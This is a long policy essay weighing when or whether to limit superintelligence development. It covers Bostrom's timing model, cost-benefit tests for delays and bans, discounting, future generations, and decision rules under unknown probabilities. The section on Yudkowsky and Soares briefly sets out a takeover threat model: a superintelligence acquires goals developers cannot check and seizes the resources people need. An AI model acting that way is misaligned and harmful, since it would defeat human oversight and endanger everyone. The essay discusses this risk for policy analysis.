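The best launch date depends on a person's age and health. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept a year's delay only if it cuts a 20 percent launch risk to about 11 percent or less. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a year and should do so for nearly any reduction in risk. Poor or unhappy people also have more reason to take the risk, as poorer people did in Jones's model.

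Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors launching superintelligence earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off than most. A critic might reply that people who have had a full life of about 70 years have little claim to more, so it would be better to wait and protect the young. Bostrom answers that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove, and that old people value their lives despite these problems. In a 1998 study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds offered a month or less.

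### Whether people would live for centuries

All of these results depend on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. Jones's planner, who expected AI to halve the death rate, would accept a risk of about 29 percent in one case, but Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls by 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk for launching now would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. A small reduction in risk would also justify waiting. For example, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 percent to 19.7 percent.

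Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections or allow people to copy their minds into computers. That is a reasonable guess about what it could eventually invent. But in his model he also assumes that everyone gets the treatments as soon as the launch succeeds. New drugs take years to test, and many people can't afford the medicines that already exist. Some of the 170,000 daily deaths would therefore continue after a successful launch, at least for a while.

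People might also learn to slow aging without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they now would from a ten-year delay. A government that wants to save lives without taking the full risk therefore has a good reason to fund research on aging and to let existing AI models work on medicine while it limits frontier models.

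### What people want besides a long life

Most people care about more than how long they will live. A grandmother with a year to live might oppose an early launch because it could kill her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that grandchildren also love their grandparents and may want an earlier launch for their sake, so these wishes roughly cancel out. This may be true of living relatives, but many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and there is no opposing wish to cancel that out.

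Like Jones's planner, the model treats a 20 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing a random fifth of humanity for certain. Some readers objected that almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, even though it would let humanity survive. Bostrom answered that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That defense is much stronger for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that launches a system it believes has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

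Few people would accept such odds even for themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this by valuing a life in proportion to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone using this formula would refuse the coin flip but accept a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life and a 40 percent chance of immediate death, because 0.6 × 2^0.74 is about 1. Most people would probably refuse that as well, so the adjustment looks too small.

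The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection more bluntly. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that an average person asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life would think the question was crazy and would not answer even 1 percent. A defender of the argument could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that paternalism. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a patient normally gives before surgery.

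Häggström is angriest about Bostrom's decision to study only living people and leave future generations for later work. He calls the explanation of this choice a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for hurrying and then disown the recommendation. This criticism is partly unfair, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept, and the paper's subtitle includes the word "existing". In reply to other critics, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it could be one part of a more complicated view. However, the abstract compares superintelligence to risky surgery without any such caveat, and a hurried policymaker might easily take that as his overall verdict.

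### How future generations change the answer

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view and argues that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add ten million years to its expected future, far more than would be lost to a delay of a century or even ten thousand years.

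In another paper from that year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so it was crucial to give it human-friendly motives. The 2003 and 2026 arguments share the premise that superintelligence could be enormously valuable and could destroy humanity. Their conclusions differ mainly because the 2003 argument includes everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 argument includes only people alive now.

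Even a modest concern for future people makes the preferred delay much longer. Suppose the risk of launching today is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In the undiscounted timing model, someone who wanted only to maximize the life expectancy of living people would launch after about nine years, when the risk would be 32 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 percent.

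Bostrom has pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The 2003 view therefore describes government behavior poorly, but that doesn't make the 2026 view accurate. Governments plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for centuries, and few voters would accept human extinction in exchange for living longer themselves. Most people's values probably lie between the two views, and those values favor a longer wait than the 2026 tables suggest.

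### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't choose or check the goals that AI systems acquire in training, so a superintelligence would probably be misaligned and take the resources people need to live. They add that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

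Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree on an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, though, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to build it safely.

Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by observing that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. This is true of everyone alive today, but ordinarily they would die at different times and leave descendants. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, repeats the slogan and adds that a pause would probably frighten investors and end the AI boom, after which progress would be hard to restart. If so, even a short pause could lead to as many deaths as a long one.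 But companies could still earn money from existing models during a pause, so investors would have some reason to stay.

The two sides disagree about facts as well as values. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is close to certain and that today's researchers are unlikely to reduce it quickly. Someone who shared those beliefs could use Bostrom's model to defend a very long ban. If the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent, the best wait is 93 years, even though about nine in ten of the people whose interests the model counts would be dead by then.

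## What ordinary cost-benefit analysis says about preventing extinction

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to pay for small reductions in the risk of death. An agency estimates how many lives a policy will save, multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life, and compares the result with the policy's cost. US agencies have had to analyze major regulations this way since the 1980s. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to disasters that could kill most of humanity. They conclude that governments should do much more to prevent such disasters, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

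### Why the longtermist argument demands too much

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future, including on people not yet born, matter greatly to what people should do now. The best-known longtermist argument for preventing extinction is that a future with more good lives is better, so losing everyone who could live in the future would be an overwhelming loss. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* helped make this argument famous.

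Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify almost any sacrifice. If 10 trillion people could live in the future and each counts as much as a person alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 10 million lives. At $10 million per life, that is worth $100 trillion, or more than three years of US GDP. A government that followed this reasoning would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay researchers in slightly risky fields large salaries to do something else. No democratic government could keep such a policy for long, because most voters care about future generations only to a limited extent.

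### What prevention is worth to living Americans

Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% per century

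If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. Such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

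0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last step is to discount the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years. The $7 million and the 7 percent are both the least favorable figures in the official guidance they use. With $11.8 million a life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

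The calculation depends on the 0.1-point figure, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgment, but not directly on the disputed 17 percent. They defend the figure by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours. The package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one in every thousand of these worlds, which seems modest, though nobody can check it.

AI safety and governance also account for little of the projected cost, at most $10 billion, while pandemic precautions account for more than nine-tenths. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion needs to lower it by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to be worthwhile. The case for funding AI safety research is therefore much stronger than the case for the package as a whole.

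### What Ord thinks they give up

Ord replied in an online discussion that Shulman and Thornley give up too much by leaving out future generations, and he doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify enough spending. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and by his estimate its government values a life at about a fifth as much. So the same package would bring the British about $26 billion in benefits, far less than it costs. Even in the United States, the package's benefits barely exceed its cost on the cautious assumptions, so some parts of it probably cost more than they bring in benefits.

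He also rejected the idea that caring about future people leads to unlimited sacrifice. Someone can think that extinction would be uniquely bad and still believe that there are limits to what governments may ask of their citizens. Ord himself suggests that the world might eventually spend 1 percent of its income on protecting its future. Elected leaders also do more than serve voters' narrow interests, and people admire those who persuaded the public to accept a moral cause, such as ending slavery.

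Thornley answered that the figures were deliberately cautious and that countries could share the costs. He agreed that longtermists should try to persuade the public. If they succeed, citizens will be willing to pay more for future people's sake, and governments should count that willingness as a benefit. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, for instance, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a disaster could rebuild civilization. But he opposes a government going far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay. He added that a government can't use the more moderate moral arguments to decide when to stop, because they include no standard for how much risk a policy must remove for each billion dollars it costs.

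Ord is right that democracies can act on moral ideals, but Thornley's last point is important for limits on AI, because a government choosing between a two-month test and a ten-year ban needs to know how much added safety would justify each.

### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones asks how much people should spend to reduce the risk from AI in particular. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. But people should pay the full amount only for something that removes the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on how well the spending works. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

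s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. At that value, spending 1 percent more would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The value of a life is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the value of a life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

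Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of them. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. With GDP at $85,000 per person, it comes to $3,400 each, which was worth paying if it prevented at least one death for every nine that still occurred. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing it.

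Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In the main case, the risk over the next decade is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in 65 percent of them the best choice was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of them it was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. For example, the best choice is to spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main case.

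These results are too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That is more than the $100,000 a person should pay to remove the whole risk, yet in the model it removes only a third of the risk. The cause seems to be mismatched units. The March 2025 version of the paper measures spending in decades of GDP but the value of a life in single years, which makes the benefits look ten times too large. With matching units, the best choice in the main case is to spend nothing. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only $25,000 per person.

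The simpler formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, so it comes to about $1,000 per person in total, or roughly 0.2 percent of consumption a year over a decade. For the whole United States that is $340 billion, which is close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but all of it would go toward reducing AI risk. Even after the correction, Jones's reasoning supports a large program of safety research if his guess about effectiveness is right. It doesn't show that spending 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. That spending would cost $8,500 per person over ten years and, to be justified, would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk.

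### A break-even test for limits

Neither paper shows that a government should limit AI development. Shulman and Thornley's package pays for research and doesn't restrict what AI companies build. They mention very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a strongly longtermist government would impose, since citizens might miss out on cures and better products. Jones takes AI development as given and models only how much to spend on making it safer.

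Spending on safety and slowing AI development can be hard to separate in practice. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk from AI would also affect how people develop it. Gans, an economist who heard Jones's paper at a conference, goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. That probably underrates safety research, but if it were true, the amount people would pay for safety would measure how much growth they should give up. The Covid comparison already works this way, because the 4 percent was lost economic activity, not research spending.

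The same value of life can therefore test a limit. In the inequality (p − q) × L > B, let B be the limit's cost per person and L be $10 million, the value of that person's life. The limit is worthwhile if

reduction in extinction risk > cost per person ÷ $10 million

The table applies this test to the costs worked out earlier for a hypothetical country with a GDP of $85,000 per person, where AI speeds up growth for ten years.

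| Limit | Growth with AI | Cost per person | Risk it must remove, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month delay | 3% | $1,600 | 0.016 |
| One-year delay | 3% | $9,700 | 0.1 |
| One-year delay | 4.5% | $26,000 | 0.26 |
| One-year delay | 10% | $108,000 | 1.1 |
| First ten years of a ban | 3% | $54,000 | 0.54 |
| First ten years of a ban | 10% | $541,000 | 5.4 |

Whether a limit on AI can pass a cost-benefit test depends on the size of the extinction risk, which is disputed. The median estimate among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 3 percent. If they are right, a one-year delay has to remove about a thirtieth of the risk to pass when AI raises growth to 3 percent, and more than a third when AI raises growth to 10 percent. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38 percent. If that is right, the delay has to remove a quarter of the risk when AI raises growth to 3 percent.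 With growth at 10 percent, it fails even if it removes the whole risk.

The threshold for the 10 percent case is somewhat too high because it leaves out diminishing marginal utility. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, losing $108,000 over those ten years is as bad as losing about $64,000 at today's income. The delay then has to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.64 percentage points instead of 1.1.

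If a delay in AI also postpones medical progress, it must reduce extinction risk by more to be justified. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, an extra 0.08 percent of people would die during a one-year delay. Because lives are on both sides of the comparison, their dollar value cancels out, and the delay must reduce extinction risk by another 0.08 percentage points. With 3 percent growth, the total reduction needed is about 0.18 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, it is about 0.5 points.

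This calculation counts every death equally, but most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children and young adults. If the people AI would save could expect ten more years of life and the average person has 40, counting years of life instead of deaths reduces the extra 0.08 points to 0.02. Treatments that reversed aging would have the opposite effect, since each person who died waiting for them would lose far more than ten years.

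### Whether $10 million a life fits extinction

The $10 million figure is based on small risks, such as those workers demand extra pay to take. Someone on an average income couldn't pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk of death, so the figure is less reliable for large risks. This is a bigger problem for a tax than for a limit on AI, because a limit mostly takes away income that people don't have yet.

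Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, argues that governments don't seem to share Jones's assumption that extinction is as bad as the same number of separate deaths. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on defending the planet from asteroids since 2015. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk, lowering the chance over ten years that an asteroid wipes out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would suggest. If $0.75 million were the right figure for AI too, a delay costing $9,700 per person would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1.3 percentage points, instead of 0.1, to be worthwhile.

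This is weak evidence that people value their lives less when everyone would die together. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm may have found a cheap way to protect themselves, so the alarm's cost per life saved doesn't show how much they value their life. Chevalier's inference works only if each additional dollar spent on asteroid defense would buy as much protection as the dollars already spent, which she acknowledges may be false. She also suggests that spending may be low because the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, or because countries leave the cost to one another. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense.

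People may also think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Because these answers change so easily, $10 million is a reasonable starting point but not a precise measure.

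### Discounting and people not yet born

Discounting makes little difference to the test if extinction would come soon. Suppose a one-year delay costs $9,700 spread over ten years and might prevent an extinction at the end of them. To pass the test, the delay has to reduce the risk by 0.11 percentage points at a discount rate of 3 percent, and by 0.13 points at 7 percent. Both thresholds stay close to 0.1 because the costs are spread over the decade and so are discounted too. If the extinction would happen in 50 years, the thresholds rise to 0.36 and 2 points. They would be higher still after accounting for the many citizens alive today who would have died of other causes by then.

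Counting future people lowers the thresholds, mostly when later generations are included. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025, so adding those born between 2025 and the catastrophe changes little. In one version of his model, Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present population. He values each of those lives at twice that of an average living American, who has already lived about half of theirs. This triples the value of preventing extinction, so the $9,700 delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points.

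Ord's objection about small countries is also weaker against a limit on AI than against a fixed package of spending. A smaller population receives less total benefit from a limit, but it also gives up less total growth, so population size doesn't affect the result of the test. A lower value of life still raises the threshold, unless the country also loses less per person.

### Thorstad's objections

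If future generations could number in the trillions, the thresholds would fall almost to zero, and the longtermist argument would again justify nearly any limit. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger can't easily reach this conclusion, because removing one danger gains little if others remain. Growiec and Prettner gave much the same reason.

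In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of all later centuries is v × (1 − r) ÷ r. Those centuries are worth only 4v if r is 20 percent, but almost 1,000v if r is 0.1 percent. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v in either case. Even a policy that lowered the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of v when r is 20 percent.

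The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad agrees this could make prevention enormously valuable. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety. He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day, who should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but should try to enjoy the days they have left if it lasts a year.

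Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Greater wisdom and international cooperation might reduce it, but probably not a thousandfold, and settlers on Mars would have little protection from a hostile superintelligence. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by helping people control other threats. This is a large omission for a debate about AI, because if AI could do this, a safe transition to advanced AI would be especially valuable.

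Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that longtermists often exaggerate the value of preventing extinction by using the total risk over all of history instead of the risk in a given period, and by ignoring both the other dangers that would remain and how populations change. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of reaching near-zero risk keeps the expected value of prevention very large. Thorstad's own numbers support this. A 1 percent chance that the 160-century case is right adds 1.6 centuries to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, 16 times the value in his simplest model. But calculations that depend so heavily on one unlikely case also lead to the extreme sacrifices Shulman and Thornley want to avoid.

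Even Thorstad's simplest model gives future people considerable weight. With a risk of 20 percent a century, surviving the present century is worth five centuries of human life, counting this one. The average living person has about 40 years left, so if the population stays constant, humanity has about twelve times as much to lose as the people now alive. If a government counted present and future people equally, the $9,700 delay would need to remove only about 0.008 percentage points of risk to be justified. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to challenge precautions whose benefits to living people already justify their cost, so it leaves the thresholds in the table unchanged.

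## Deciding when the probabilities are not known

The break-even test needs an estimate of how much extinction risk a limit would remove. Some people think nobody can defend such an estimate, because the published ones disagree so widely. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight argued that having no defensible odds differs from ordinary risk. A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can calculate the odds. Someone who can list the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them odds faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under it. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), none of them is the best, and people can at most choose reasonably.

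### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a government must choose between banning frontier AI development and allowing it. AI is either safe or dangerous, and dangerous AI will kill everyone unless the ban stops it. Death costs each person $10 million, as before. The ban costs each person $500,000, close to the earlier figure for a ten-year ban when AI would raise growth to 10 percent. The table shows each person's loss compared with having safe AI and no ban.

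| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10 million | $0 |
| Ban | $500,000 | $500,000 |

To use expected value, the government guesses the probability p that AI is dangerous and picks the option with the smaller expected loss. That loss is p × $10 million without a limit and $500,000 with the ban, so the ban is better if p is above 5 percent. A government with no idea what p is might treat the two columns as equally likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this arbitrary in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), because ignorance is no reason to think the chances are equal. The result also depends on how the government divides the possibilities. If it split the second column into "safe and very useful" and "safe but disappointing", the chance of danger would drop from a half to a third.

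Under the maximin rule, the government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $10 million per person without a limit and $500,000 with the ban, so the government picks the ban. It would do the same if the ban cost $9 million per person, or if almost everyone thought AI was safe.

Under the minimax regret rule, the government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have. Without a limit, the largest regret is $9.5 million, if AI is dangerous. With the ban, it is $500,000, if AI is safe. The government again picks the ban, but would not if the ban cost more than $5 million per person.

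*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines the rules in general terms. If w(c, s) is the welfare that option c produces when s is true, and π(s) is the guessed probability of s, they are

expected value: choose c to maximize the sum of π(s) × w(c, s) over every s

maximin: choose c to maximize the lowest w(c, s)

minimax regret: choose c to minimize the largest value of [highest welfare possible in s − w(c, s)]

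The last two rules don't require probabilities, but they can lead to the same choices as assuming particular ones. In the table above, minimizing regret leads to the same choice as putting the chance of danger at 50 percent, and maximin leads to the same choice as being certain that AI is dangerous. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds a similar result for a choice between a familiar policy and a new one with uncertain effects. Maximin favors the familiar policy whatever the evidence, while minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that the new policy's effect is halfway between its best and worst possible values.

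Minimizing regret often means choosing a mix of the options. Suppose an old treatment saves 50 percent of patients, and a new one saves somewhere between 30 and 90 percent. A hospital that used maximin would give everyone the old treatment. A hospital that minimized regret would give the new one to two-thirds of its patients, so that its survival rate would be at most about 13 percentage points below the best possible result. A mix doesn't work for extinction, because a dangerous AI built in one country could kill people in all the others.

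### Weak and strong precaution

Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that they should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. *Precautions & nature* counts at least 20 incompatible definitions, ranging from some that no reasonable person could reject to others that would transform regulation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes well-known weak and strong versions of the principle. Under the weak version, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it. Under the strong version, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment,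 and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Applied to AI, the weak version would stop a government from using scientific doubt as its only reason to do nothing, while the strong version would require developers to show that a model is safe before they build it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the usual complaint that the weak version of the principle is empty and the strong version irrational. The weak version does rule out opposing limits solely because nobody has proved the danger, as some people do. But it permits only cost-effective measures, and it is hard to know which measures are cost-effective without probabilities.

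Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is already part of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. In their view, general agreement among experts that the risk isn't zero is enough to trigger this obligation. Almost any powerful technology would meet that standard, so even if they are right about the law, their argument doesn't show how strict the regulation should be.

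### When doing without AI is also dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution, made in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that a government applying it consistently could neither act nor do nothing, because there are risks either way. For example, AI might kill everyone, but it might also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise do so.

A third column shows how much this damages the worst-case rules. Suppose it covers the possibility, which may be extremely unlikely, that AI is safe and is also the only thing that could stop some other disaster from killing everyone. The loss in that column is $0 without a limit and $10 million with the ban. Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin favors neither. The largest regret is still $9.5 million without a limit but rises to $10 million with the ban, so minimax regret switches from favoring the ban to favoring having no limit.

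The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when maximin makes sense, building on work by John Rawls. His example is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, and Gardiner gives four conditions that explain why:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
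2. People care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The fourth condition could remove the third column from the table. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years without AI and have other defenses against pandemics, so extinction for lack of AI seems less realistic than extinction because of it. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgment about probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes this objection to any plausibility threshold. He thinks policymakers can't avoid probabilities, since every choice, including doing nothing, amounts to a bet. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that doesn't mean the dogs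 know the odds.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an average American might care fairly little about faster growth but would care a great deal about living twice as long. A poor person would care about both.

Sunstein rejects maximin for most regulation. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls it "a terrible idea", but makes exceptions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His 2024 essay adds that the rule is most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't cost too much. He warns that eliminating the worst case could also eliminate "miracles", and that a country that spent heavily to prevent one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for other very bad hazards, even ones with a 90 percent chance of happening. Even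 so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise, and AI is one of his examples.

These conditions are hard for a limit on AI to meet because it would have to be both cheap and completely effective. A ban might remove the worst case but would cost a great deal. A two-month test is cheap, but extinction remains possible with the test in place, so maximin ranks it no higher than having no limit. Phillips-Robins notes the same problem for pandemics, which no policy can rule out. Tokson recommends maximin for AI while praising SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements but that the governor later vetoed. The bill could have made catastrophe less likely, which is a good reason to support it, but it would not have changed the worst case.

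Governments can do better if they know at least a range for the probability, a situation Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Suppose they agree only that the risk of extinction is between 0.1 and 10 percent. By the earlier calculation for 3 percent growth, a two-month delay has to remove at least 0.016 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. If the test that causes the delay removes a fifth of the risk, it removes at least 0.02 points, so it is worthwhile anywhere in the range. The $500,000 ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5 percent, so knowing the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

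### Why waiting can be worth its cost

Extinction is permanent, but a government can usually lift a limit. This gives a separate argument for delay, because waiting keeps both options open while people learn whether AI is dangerous. Suppose the chance of danger is 4 percent, and a one-year delay costs each person $100,000 if AI turns out to be safe. If the year of research settles the question, the government can then ban dangerous AI or allow safe AI. The expected losses are

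no limit: 0.04 × $10 million = $400,000

ban now: $500,000

wait, then decide: 0.04 × $500,000 + 0.96 × $100,000 = $116,000

Waiting is better than allowing AI at once or banning it at any probability between about 1 percent and certainty, so the government hardly needs to know the probability. The choice depends much more on how much people learn while waiting. If a year of research would reveal a real danger only half the time, waiting is best only when the probability is between about 2 and 8 percent. Below that range the government should allow AI at once, and above it the ban is better. At 4 percent, the delay is justified only if research has at least about a one-in-four chance of revealing the danger.

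### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually reveal serious harms, after 20 years on average. Every industry using the technology at that point suffers damage worth between one and five times its output, and half of those industries can't switch back.

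Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is harmful, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, only about 3 percent of industries should be using the new one after 20 years, but more than three-quarters should be after 40. The industries where it could do the least damage should adopt it first.

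If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. One reason is that a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that with such fast improvement, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of their total value. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only if the damage would exceed the benefits. In industries where the damage would be smaller than that, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

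The case for going slowly depends on the assumption that people learn about the harms over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving at the same rate while industries wait. It therefore supports limits on using AI better than limits on developing it, which would slow that improvement. The model also fits extinction poorly, because its damage grows with the number of industries that use the technology, while a single dangerous system in one laboratory might be enough to kill everyone, even if it had few customers.

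### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024; published in a journal in 2025) changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In Gans's model, people discover harms by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. He calls this "learning by doing" and calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning".

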